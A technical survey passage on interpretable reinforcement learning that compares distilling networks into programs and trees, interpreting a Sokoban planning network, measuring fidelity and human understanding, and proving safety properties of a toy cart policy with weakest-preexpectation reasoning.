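The program uses two of the 29 sensors and sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly on the centre line. A trace would show which target applied and how much each term contributed, but not why the last constant is 48.79. The program was slower than the network it imitated. It took 62 seconds a lap on the easier track, against the network's 54, and 2:39 on a harder track, Aalborg, against 1:50. On the easier track, a program with no if-else was only 0.04 seconds slower than this one, so the if-else, though the most readable line in the program, may have mattered very little there.

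A network may also behave in ways that no program in the language can express. PROPEL, a 2019 successor to NDPS, deals with this by training the network while it searches for the program, and by stopping the network from moving too far from what a program can do (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*).

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, fit decision trees, which are nested if-else tests like the cart's program. Their algorithm, VIPER, also collects examples by running the current tree and looking up the network's action in each state. It then weights each state s by the cost of the worst mistake there:

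w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward that the network's policy earns from s, and Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action a first. For the slippery cart at the start of this report, the wrong action reduces the total reward by 0.46 points at a gap of three, 4.41 at a gap of two and 53.1 at a gap of one, where coasting means a crash. VIPER would therefore sample an example from a gap of one over 100 times as often as an example from a gap of three. If the tree is too small to be right everywhere, it will tend to make mistakes in states where they lose little reward.

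On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, while an earlier method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Bastani and colleagues limited trees in this comparison to a depth of 16, so a decision would take at most 17 steps under rules like the cart's. But the tree contains 384 tests, so a person can easily follow one run and still not know the policy. The tree also takes positions and speeds as input, so it needs other software to extract them from the screen images that the network uses.

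VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). A more basic problem is that the network's training does not favour behaviour that a small tree can copy. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, warn that a tree fitted after training can be arbitrarily worse than the network. For example, suppose a network brakes whenever a cart's speed exceeds its distance from an obstacle. A tree that tests one quantity at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase of many tests.

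### Learning the program directly

The second approach trains the program itself, so there is no network to match. Programs are hard to improve gradually, though, because a small change in a program's text can completely change its behaviour.

LEAPS, a 2021 system, makes the search smoother. As Rajabpour and colleagues explain, LEAPS first generates many random programs from a grammar. It then trains one network to compress each program into a list of numbers and another to rebuild the program from that list. The training aims to give similar lists to programs that behave similarly. LEAPS then searches for lists whose programs earn a high reward. It uses the networks only for the search, and the final policy is a program. The language has while-loops, so LEAPS programs need a step budget.

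State-machine policies, from 2020, suit repetitive tasks such as getting out of a tight parking space. The machine has a few modes, each with a fixed action, and tests that switch between them. The car moves forward and to the left until it is within 0.30 of the car in front, then backward and to the right, and so on until it is clear. During training, one algorithm finds good sequences of actions and another groups them into modes. The first algorithm then looks for successful sequences that are close to what the machine can do, and the cycle repeats. NDPS programs run afresh for every decision, but a state machine runs for the whole episode, so its budget has to cover the episode or reset after each action.

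*Scheduling That Speaks* applies program search to factory scheduling. Each job is a series of operations on particular machines, and the aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible. The programs use five measures, such as the share of machines that are free, to choose which scheduling rule to apply. They choose from five rules that factories already use, such as doing the shortest operation first. The search, called ProRL, changes the structure of the program at random, fits the constants of each variant, and keeps the best.

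On the largest test problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were on average 1.02% longer than the best known. Schedules from a network choosing among the same five rules were 7.06% longer, and those from a conventional solver given an hour per problem were 3.90% longer. With 15 jobs and 15 machines, ProRL's schedules were 9.14% longer than the best known, and the solver's were only 0.02% longer. ProRL trained a new program for each problem, so these results show that the search finds good schedules, but not that one program would work well on new problems.

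*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) trains programs with gradient descent. This requires small changes to have small effects, but the result of a test like d > 3 jumps between false and true. An earlier method, π-PRL, therefore replaces each test with a soft version. At a distance of four, d − 3 is 1, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻¹), gives FAST a weight of 0.73 and the rest of the program 0.27. π-PRL also blends programs of different lengths, each with its own probability. After training, it keeps the most probable program, turns its soft tests back into true-or-false tests, and trains the result further.

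The blend may depend on parts that this step throws away. DiPRL adds a penalty during training that pushes the probabilities towards a single program. The penalty is based on the entropy H, which measures how spread out the probabilities p are:

H = −Σ p log p

If two programs each have probability 0.5, H is 0.69, and keeping one discards half of the blend. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, H is 0.06 and the loss is 1%. Hu and colleagues prove that the discarded share is never more than H. Their proof doesn't cover the change from soft tests to hard ones, so the size of that loss is a matter for experiment. These are average rewards over three runs on some of the harder tasks, where higher is better:

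| Task | Network | VIPER tree | π-PRL blend | π-PRL program | π-PRL program after more training | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | −780 | −1,107 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | −657 | −997 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL's programs did much better than the other programs and trees on these tasks, although the blend scored higher on Ant CrossMaze. For balancing a pole on a moving cart, DiPRL found a policy with one test that achieves the maximum score. It pushes left if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω is positive and right otherwise, where x and v are the cart's position and velocity and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. DiPRL's programming language has no loops, and Hu and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand such programs better.

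Another possibility is to train a network that can only behave like a program. In CUSTARD, by Topin and colleagues, the network receives only a range for each quantity in the state, not its exact value. At each step it either acts or incurs a small penalty to narrow a range with a test. For the cart, it would start with "d is between 1 and 6", test whether d is above 3, and, if so, issue FAST. The network's choices depend only on the test results, so they form a decision tree. Following both results of every test writes out the tree exactly, so its fidelity is perfect. The penalty also discourages extra steps in a decision, which a designer with a tight step budget might want.

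In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) train a network whose units behave approximately like "and" and "or". They then remove connections one at a time, keeping each removal only if the agent's behaviour stays the same, or nearly the same for a policy that chooses at random. Next, they round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6 and read off logical rules. For policies without random choices, the translation works in both directions, so an engineer can correct a rule, load it back into the network and continue to use the network for its speed.

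### Turning a recurrent network into a state machine

A recurrent network has a memory, a list of numbers it updates at each decision. Saulières describes two works, from 2019 and 2021, that convert such networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which each state has one fixed output, here an action.

The basic idea is to run the network many times, round its memory to a small set of values, and treat each value as a state. A table then records which state follows each state and observation, and states that always lead to the same behaviour can merge. Suppose a recurrent network has learned to drive the cart that must never go FAST twice in a row. The result might be this machine, which starts in the SLOW state:

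| Current state | Next state if d is 4 or more | Next state if d is 2 or 3 | Next state if d is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLOW | FAST | SLOW | STOP |
| FAST | SLOW | SLOW | STOP |

Starting from a distance of six, the machine issues FAST, SLOW, SLOW, SLOW and STOP, the same commands as the hand-written program with a flag. Each decision takes one lookup, and a reader can see what the memory is for.

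The rounding may merge memories that the network treats differently. If the network adds up evidence over 50 observations, two or three states can't represent the total. The table also has entries only for situations that came up during the recorded runs, so the machine can get stuck in a new one, just as the first cart program got stuck at a gap of one. An engineer could run the machine in place of the network after filling in the missing entries, or keep the network and use the machine as a summary.

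### Finding the algorithm inside a network

The fourth approach is to leave the network in place and try to explain its internal numbers. The most detailed work on a trained policy concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found that the network contains a plan that predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent often walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network time to improve the plan. Training encouraged this habit. Each decision uses a fixed amount of computation, but the network can improve a plan over many decisions, so a limit per decision wouldn't restrict the total computation that goes into a plan.

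Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network makes its plan. The network has three layers and runs through them three times per move. Its memory includes 96 grids of numbers, called channels, that match the layout of the board. Many channels stand for a direction. In a "right" channel, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a plan in roughly this way:

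1. It places positive numbers near the boxes and targets.
2. Repeated patterns of weights extend these into paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Straight paths get more weight than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. Where two paths compete for a box, the one with higher numbers suppresses the other.

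This supplies the meaning missing from the earlier network's trace, where nobody knew what unit 17 stood for. A reader can treat a line such as "the right channel is high at this square" as a prediction and check it against the next push.

The network also doesn't compare the lengths of paths, although the training penalty of 0.1 points per move might suggest that it does. The strength of a path doesn't depend on its length. The network usually picks the shorter path because it connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. A program written as "choose the shortest path" would match the network on most levels but would not describe how it works.

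The description is not yet a complete program. The researchers found no clear pattern in 21 of the 96 channels. They studied one network in detail and found the same main mechanisms in four others with the same design.

### Measuring fidelity

The simplest measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the program and the network choose the same action, but it can be very misleading. Suppose a network behaves like the cart's program, going FAST at distances of four to six, SLOW at two and three, and stopping at one. A copy that differs only by going FAST at one agrees with the network at five of the six distances and crashes every time. A copy that stops at one and goes SLOW everywhere else agrees at only three of the six and never crashes. Bastani and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which one policy disagrees with the network in a single state and earns nothing, while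 another disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum reward.

Comparing total rewards avoids this problem, but two policies can earn the same reward in different ways. The slow copy of the cart's program would safely replace the network, but it would poorly explain why the network went FAST.

Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, combine the two measures in order to fit a simple policy to a network. Their guarantee is:

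J(simple) − J(network) ≥ A − γ/(2(1 − γ)³) · D²

J is the expected total reward. A is the average gain from the simple policy's choices in the states that the network visits, which is negative if those choices are worse. D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and γ is the discount. The guarantee is weak for tasks with many steps. With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000, so even if D is only 0.01, the last term allows a loss of 49.5 when the largest possible total is 100. The formula is more useful as a training goal, because it makes the algorithm copy the network everywhere, but most closely where the choice of action matters. Dispoto and colleagues have stock trading in mind, where profit depends mainly on a few days' decisions about whether to buy.

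All these measures also depend on which states the test includes. In a simplified version of Pong, a network and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it both achieved perfect scores. A verification tool then found a starting position from which the tree loses and the network doesn't. Accidents tend to happen in rare situations like this, so 99% agreement on ordinary runs is weak evidence that the program explains a particular crash.

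A description of a network's internal workings needs a different test: researchers change the internal numbers and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In the 2025 Sokoban study, erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that seemed to hold the plan reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, so the plan is mostly but not entirely where the description places it. The researchers also changed channels to make the agent take a different action than it was about to. This worked 99.7% of the time for the channels that collect the next action, 86.3% for those that plan box movements and 53.2% for those that plan the agent's own movements. The last group matters only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test didn't separate those cases.

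Finally, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 puzzle. These tests show that the parts they identified do much of what the description predicts. A stricter test would be to write the description as a program and compare its moves with the network's on new puzzles.

### Do programs transfer better than networks?

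Apart from readability, one reason the early papers gave for replacing networks with programs was that programs seemed to work in new situations where networks failed. In the 2018 TORCS tests, the program finished laps on all four new tracks, and the network crashed on all four.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the network crashed because it had learned to drive too fast. The reward in TORCS is:

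β · v · cos θ − |v · sin θ| − v · |d|

Here v is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues trained new networks with β = 0.5, which halves the reward for moving forward:

| Training track | Networks that learned to finish a lap | New track | Share of those that finished |
|---|---|---|---|
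| G-Track-1 | 13 of 30 | G-Track-2 | 76% |
| | | E-Road | 69% |
| Aalborg | 4 of 15 | Alpine-2 | 100% |
| | | Ruudskogen | 100% |

So networks can transfer to new tracks, and the original comparison partly tested the reward. But more than half of the new networks never learned their training track. Speed may not fully explain transfer, because the program lapped G-Track-1 in 1:01, faster than the cautious networks' 1:17, and still transferred in all three of its runs. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also stop transferring if the search found ones better suited to the training track.

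Their second comparison uses Karel, a simulated robot that does small jobs on a grid. Policies trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and then had to do the same jobs on a 100 × 100 grid. LEAPS programs can only test the cells around the robot, but one of the original networks saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same limited view as the programs, plus the robot's last action. A score of 1 is perfect:

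| Policy | Grid | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| | 100 × 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Network that sees the whole grid | Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| | 100 × 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recurrent network with a limited view | Small | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
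| | 100 × 100 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Simple network with a limited view and the last action | Small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| | 100 × 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the program on every task. It failed on the large grid only in Harvester, where the program also failed. A policy with a limited view can learn to follow the right-hand wall of a maze, which works at any size. Much of the programs' advantage therefore seems to have come from what the language let them observe. A designer could give a network the same inputs without making it more readable.

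The parking task gave a mixed result. When the space became tighter, the success rate of the state machines fell from 26% to 16% and that of the networks from 86% to 18%. The networks' rate was still slightly higher, but two of the 30 state machines solved all 100 of the harder test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

Rajabpour and colleagues still think programs have an advantage, and that these benchmarks are too easy to show it. They propose tasks that require a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which networks have trouble learning. Their example is a maze with few walls, where following the right-hand wall doesn't work and the agent has to remember where it has been. They used a language model to write and improve Python programs for it. After 21 rounds, the model produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that keeps a queue of places to explore and finds the shortest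 route. The program scored 1.00 on both 20 × 20 and 100 × 100 mazes, while a recurrent network scored 0.09 and 0.11.

This is weak evidence about transfer, because the network never learned the small mazes. The program's result also comes from a single run, and breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant places in the maze, which a real cart can't do. A queue also makes it harder to set a step budget. The search may have to visit every open cell, up to 400 in the small maze and 10,000 in the large one, so a budget that is more than large enough for the training maze could stop the program long before it finds a route through the larger one.

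## Do people understand a policy because they can step through it?

People can follow every step of a policy's decision without understanding the policy. One reason is that simulatability has two senses: how hard it is to work out a single action by hand, and how hard it is to read the whole policy. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from Lipton.

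A policy that takes few steps to pick an action can still take a long time to read in full. VIPER's tree for Pong needs at most 16 comparisons to pick an action, but it contains 384 tests. A network with eight inputs, four hidden units and four outputs needs 48 multiplications to pick an action, but it has only 56 parameters. The tree is therefore quicker to step through for a single action, while the network is quicker to read in full, though someone who reads all of it may not understand it.

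### A computer's effort as a stand-in for a person's

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues measured a computer's running time instead. The year before, *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) had described simulatability as the time a person needs to compute a model's output, so running time was a natural substitute.

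The 2025 study used imitation to fit about 40,000 simpler policies to trained networks for 16 control tasks and video games. The simpler policies were weighted sums of the inputs, small networks, and decision trees, including oblique trees, whose tests combine several inputs. The study used the time to pick one action as a proxy for the first sense of simulatability and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the second.

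Before comparing policies, they rewrote them as plain Python that does one operation after another. Here is one example in simpler notation. It drives a car that sits in a valley and has too little power to go straight up the hill:

```
push left:    score = 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
do nothing:   score = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.63
push right:   score = −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054
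take the action with the highest score
```

In its original form, this policy is a single call to a library function, which hides the arithmetic. Libraries can also do many multiplications at once, so a large policy may take hardly any longer to run than a small one. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies in that form, policies of the same type got almost the same scores regardless of how many parameters they had. Differences appeared only after the policies were rewritten. Earlier research with people had found that a tree's size affects how easy it is to understand.

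The two measures then gave different results for trees and networks, much as the Pong example suggests. Trees did better on time, but networks could do better on size when the number of parameters was similar.

On LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, policies could become simpler up to a point without earning less reward, and a small network offered the best balance of reward and simplicity. On Pong, the best balance came from a tree, and only fairly simple policies solved the game. None of the simplified policies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers. So a designer can't assume that a tree is always the best choice.

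No people took part in this study, and operations that are easy for a computer can be hard for a person. A processor multiplies two decimals about as fast as it compares them, but a person finds comparing them much easier. The measures also don't account for what the quantities mean, so renaming "velocity" to "x₂" would not change the running time.

A reader may also carry out the steps without learning what the policy does. Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and moving right at a speed of 0.01. The scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.40, −0.75 and 0.35, so the policy pushes left. In both cases it pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed. This is what most people would want to know about the policy, but a reader has to compare several runs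 to find it.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use another proxy, the number of leaves in a tree (the places where a path ends in an action). They cut a tree for a version of LunarLander from 1,024 leaves to 32, and its average reward fell from 236.5 to 206.4. The smaller tree is quicker to read, but they point out that people may find a larger tree clearer if its tests use familiar quantities. They call for user studies to find out which measures track human understanding.

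### People doing the arithmetic

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested the step count by asking 1,000 participants to run small models by hand. Each model took a few numbers as input and output yes or no. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions (weighted sums that a formula turns into a probability), and neural networks with three hidden units.

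The number of operations a program performs to reach an answer depends on the input as well as the model. In one tree, an input that went through five tests took 17 operations, and one that went through ten took 32.

As the count rose, people took longer and made more mistakes. They got 717 of 930 answers right with the trees, 592 with logistic regression and 556 with the networks. Half of the correct answers were yes, so guessing would have got about 465 right. People did fairly close to guessing on the networks, which had only three hidden units, even though a form led them through each multiplication.

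Complexity is less clearly linked to mistakes than to the time people take. Slack and colleagues cite six earlier studies, with 900 people in total, in which more complex sets of rules took longer to work through but did not significantly affect accuracy.

Their own experiment used single decisions, but a policy makes a sequence of them. Someone following a whole episode has to repeat the calculation for each decision, so Kohler and colleagues suggest also measuring effort over the episode.

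### Judging every possible run

People usually inspect a policy to find out whether something bad can ever happen, not just to learn its next action, and the answer depends on every possible run. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well people answer such questions, using specifications instead of policies. A specification is a logical formula that a run must satisfy. These were written in signal temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "at every moment from 0 to 10, the distance is at least 1" or "at some moment from 0 to 10, the distance is exactly 1".

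Of the 62 participants, 13 considered themselves familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case gave the starting positions and a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for blue, whether some of those plans would lose it, or whether no plan could satisfy the specification.

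On average, they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which is a dangerous kind of mistake. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same mistake is easy to make with the cart and the specification "at some moment from 0 to 10, the distance is exactly 1". A run that goes from six to four, two and one and then stops satisfies it, but so does a run that reaches one and then goes SLOW into the obstacle.

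Participants saw specifications in three formats: a formula, indented English text, and a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain the mistakes. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although all were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but those in the familiar group were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Across all participants, confidence was only 0.09 standard deviations higher for correct answers.

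These results don't apply directly to policies. A specification allows many runs, while a deterministic policy picks one action in each state, so its next action is easier to work out. But someone who reads a policy to decide whether it is safe also has to consider many runs, including those that start in unusual positions or in which the brakes slip.

The participants were also new to the task, and practice might help. "STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)" (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. The title suggests that the task remained difficult.

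Researchers rarely test claims of interpretability on people. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Smith and colleagues found human studies in only 128 (0.7%) of 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI.

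### Four questions about Ms. Pac-Man

In *ReShap* (November 2026), Qian, Guo and Zhao gave 50 participants a decision tree that imitates a network playing Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out the tree's action in four states. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They present the results as charts and don't state an overall accuracy.

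The task was almost entirely comparing numbers. The tree's inputs are 16 features that a network extracts from the game's screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning. In one question, feature 2 was 6187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6892.513.

These values don't fit the example that the paper works through, where the tree tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. They do fit a tree from an earlier version of the work, Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, which also asked about four states but had 30 participants, all with training in reinforcement learning. With that tree, the answer takes three comparisons:

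```
feature 12 ≤ 14173.283?   6892.513, so yes
feature 4 ≤ 2304.729?     765.015, so yes
feature 2 ≤ 6694.608?     6187.522, so yes  →  action 7
```

The four questions therefore seem to come from the older tree. With either tree, a person can answer correctly without knowing that the policy plays Ms. Pac-Man or whether it is running away from a ghost.

The 2026 paper also truncates its tree drawings at depth three to keep them legible, but its performance figures come from the full trees. A person who reads a drawing correctly could still predict the wrong action for the policy that was evaluated.

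Fifty people are enough for a rough estimate on a single question. If 80% of them get it right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. But answers about four states are weak evidence of how well people understand the rest of a tree, and the average could be high just because those four were easy. The study also had no comparison group that worked from a network, an equation or nothing. At most, it can show that people can follow a short path through a tree, and how quickly. The trust ratings can't establish understanding either, since Siu's participants were often confident and wrong.

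In other recent studies, participants answer questions about the agent's behaviour. In *CausalXRL* (2026), they predicted what would happen a few steps later in a strategy game. A control group could look at earlier states and at scores for how much each input contributed to a decision, but not at the causal models being tested, so comparing the groups can show whether those models help.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched two agents in a simulated search and rescue, read explanations of their behaviour, and picked an agent's next move "according to the explanation". A person can correctly work out what a wrong explanation implies, so this question tests understanding of the policy only if the explanation is accurate.

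### What a tool can answer

Software that analyses a policy doesn't have to understand it, so what matters is how quickly the software can answer questions about the policy. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compare models in this way. Their models have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, like this policy for a cart:

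```
if near then
    if wet then BRAKE
    else if heavy then BRAKE
    else COAST
else COAST
```

Suppose the obstacle is near, the track is dry and the load is heavy. The policy brakes, and its trace lists three tests: near is true, wet is false, and heavy is true. The dry track made no difference, because with a near obstacle and a heavy load, the cart brakes on a wet track too. But someone reading the trace might think the dry track was part of the reason. So an accurate trace can mislead as an explanation, even for a policy of five lines.

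Barceló and colleagues call "near and heavy" a sufficient reason, meaning a set of input values that settles the output whatever the other inputs are. They study how hard it is to find and check such reasons, along with two other questions:

| Question | Answer for the cart | Decision tree | Network without hidden layers | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to change the output? | One | Efficient | Efficient | NP-complete |
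| Do these input values settle the output? | Near and heavy do | Efficient | Efficient | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | Near and heavy | NP-complete | Efficient | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give "brake"? | Three of four, if near is true | Efficient | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody has an efficient method. Most researchers believe that none exists, and that the Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder than the NP-complete ones.

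To find the smallest change in a tree, a program works upwards from the leaves. In the cart's example, it counts the fewest input changes needed to reach COAST from each test. At the test for heavy, the current input leads to BRAKE, so reaching COAST takes one change. At the test for wet, the current input leads to heavy, so the count is still one. At the test for near, changing the input leads straight to COAST, which also takes one change. The smallest change is therefore one input, and the program has checked each test only once.

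This shortcut doesn't work for networks with hidden layers. Barceló and colleagues show that such a network can reproduce any logical formula, so some questions about networks are as hard as the corresponding questions about formulas. They also prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, under a further assumption and with a limit on the number of digits in the weights.

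These results describe the worst case, and many real models are easier. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) reports finding the smallest sufficient reasons for trees that recognise the digit 1 in images, even though the general problem is NP-complete.

Questions about a whole model can be harder to answer than questions about one input. For a network without hidden layers, a program can efficiently check whether a set of input features determines the output for one input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether the set determines the output for every input is coNP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

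Barceló and colleagues don't claim to measure human understanding, and a model that is easy for a tool to analyze can be hard for a person to understand. For example, a tool can quickly check every leaf of VIPER's Pong tree for one that moves the paddle away from the ball, but few people could keep the tree in mind.

The opposite can also happen. The weights of a network with 40 inputs and no hidden layers fit on one page, but there are about a trillion possible combinations of inputs, and nobody has an efficient general method for counting exactly how many of them lead to braking. (A program can efficiently find a close estimate, which Barceló and colleagues show is not possible in general with hidden layers, under standard assumptions.)

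For networks, running time and size predict how long it takes to verify a policy. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries for each task about whether a policy ever takes certain actions in a certain range of states. A useful query of this kind is whether the spacecraft in LunarLander ever pushes towards the ground when it is close to it. They found that the time needed to prove that the answer was no grew exponentially as the networks became larger and slower.

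A person still has to interpret the tool's output. For a specification that participants wrongly approved, a checker could have returned a plan in which blue loses. Stepping through that one plan is easier than imagining every possible plan. Siu and colleagues propose showing people example runs alongside a specification, but they have not yet tested whether this improves people's judgement.

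## What can be proved about a policy's whole run?

For a small program, we can prove a claim about every possible run, including runs that nobody has tried. One such claim is that the cart never hits the obstacle, which means that its distance d never falls below 1. Suppose d is at least 1 when a decision begins. There are three cases:

- If d is 4 or more, the cart goes FAST and moves two cells, so d is at least 2 afterwards.
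- If d is 2 or 3, the cart goes SLOW and moves one cell, so d is at least 1 afterwards.
- If d is 1, the cart stops, and d is still 1.

So if d is at least 1 before a decision, it is at least 1 afterwards, and the claim holds for every run that starts at a distance of 1 or more. A statement that stays true after every step is called an invariant. The proof is the same length whether the cart starts six cells away or six million. Showing that the cart eventually stops takes a separate proof with a ranking function.

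### Calculating a crash probability backwards

The proof relies on FAST moving the cart exactly two cells. Suppose the brakes and SLOW still work, but FAST slips with probability 0.1 and moves the cart four cells. The first case of the proof fails, because a slip at a distance of four takes the cart to zero.

We can still calculate how often the cart crashes by starting near the obstacle and working backwards. From one, two or three, the cart never goes FAST, so the crash probability is 0. From four, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. From six, a slip takes the cart to two, where it is safe, and a normal move takes it to four, so the probability is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A slip at six reduces the risk because the cart skips four.

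Changing the first test to "d is above 4" removes the crash. The cart then goes FAST only when d is at least five, so even a slip leaves d at one or more, and the three-case proof works again. However, a run from six without slips now takes five decisions instead of four.

Weakest-preexpectation reasoning turns this backward calculation into rules that follow the program's text. It began with Dexter Kozen's work in the 1980s, and Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan extended it to programs with open choices. We first pick a function f that gives a number for each final state, such as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Then wp(C, f) is the average value of f after running program C, as a function of the state before the run. These are the main rules, as given by Batz, Biskup and colleagues (2023), in *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, in slightly simpler notation:

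```
wp(x := E, f)              =  f with E in place of x
wp(C₁; C₂, f)              =  wp(C₁, wp(C₂, f))
wp({C₁} [p] {C₂}, f)       =  p · wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) · wp(C₂, f)
wp(if b then C₁ else C₂, f) =  wp(C₁, f) where b is true, wp(C₂, f) where b is false
wp(while b do C, f)        =  the smallest g that equals f where b is false
                              and wp(C, g) where b is true
```

The cart's whole trip is a loop, and leaving the loop corresponds to stopping or crashing:

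```
while d > 1:
    if d > 3 then {d := d − 4} [0.1] {d := d − 2}
    else d := d − 1
```

The assignment and choice rules give 0.1 · g(d − 4) + 0.9 · g(d − 2) for FAST. At a distance of four, this is 0.1 · g(0) + 0.9 · g(2) = 0.1, as before. The loop rule uses the smallest g because a loop that never ends would otherwise have many solutions. A run that never ends should contribute zero because it never reaches a final state.

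Batz and colleagues also give small-step rules that describe how programs in the same language run. These rules define a Markov decision process, and earlier work proved that wp equals the average reward in that process. A result about wp, which is calculated without running the program, is therefore also a result about the program's traces.

No algorithm can calculate g for every loop, but a person can propose a function I and check a single pass through the loop. If wp(C, I) is no more than I wherever the loop continues, and f is no more than I wherever it ends, then I is an upper bound on g. For the cart with the corrected test, I can be 1 if d is below 1 and 0 otherwise. Checking this I repeats the three-case proof and shows that the crash probability is zero.

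A lower bound needs more than this check. Suppose the cart is at a distance of two on ice, where SLOW never moves it. The claim "the cart stops safely with probability 1" passes the corresponding one-pass check, since nothing changes from one pass to the next, but the cart never stops. For bounded quantities such as probabilities, also proving that the loop ends with probability 1 is enough.

### Letting the calculation choose the tests

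Batz and colleagues use these rules to fill in open choices. Here is the cart's loop with the choice of speed left entirely open:

```
while d > 1:
    if true → FAST
    or true → SLOW
```

Both tests are always true, so the program may take either option at any distance. The method compares the value of f that each option leads to, and tightens each test so that an option is available only where it is at least as good as the other. Using the same I as before, the crash values are:

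| Distance | FAST | SLOW |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0 |

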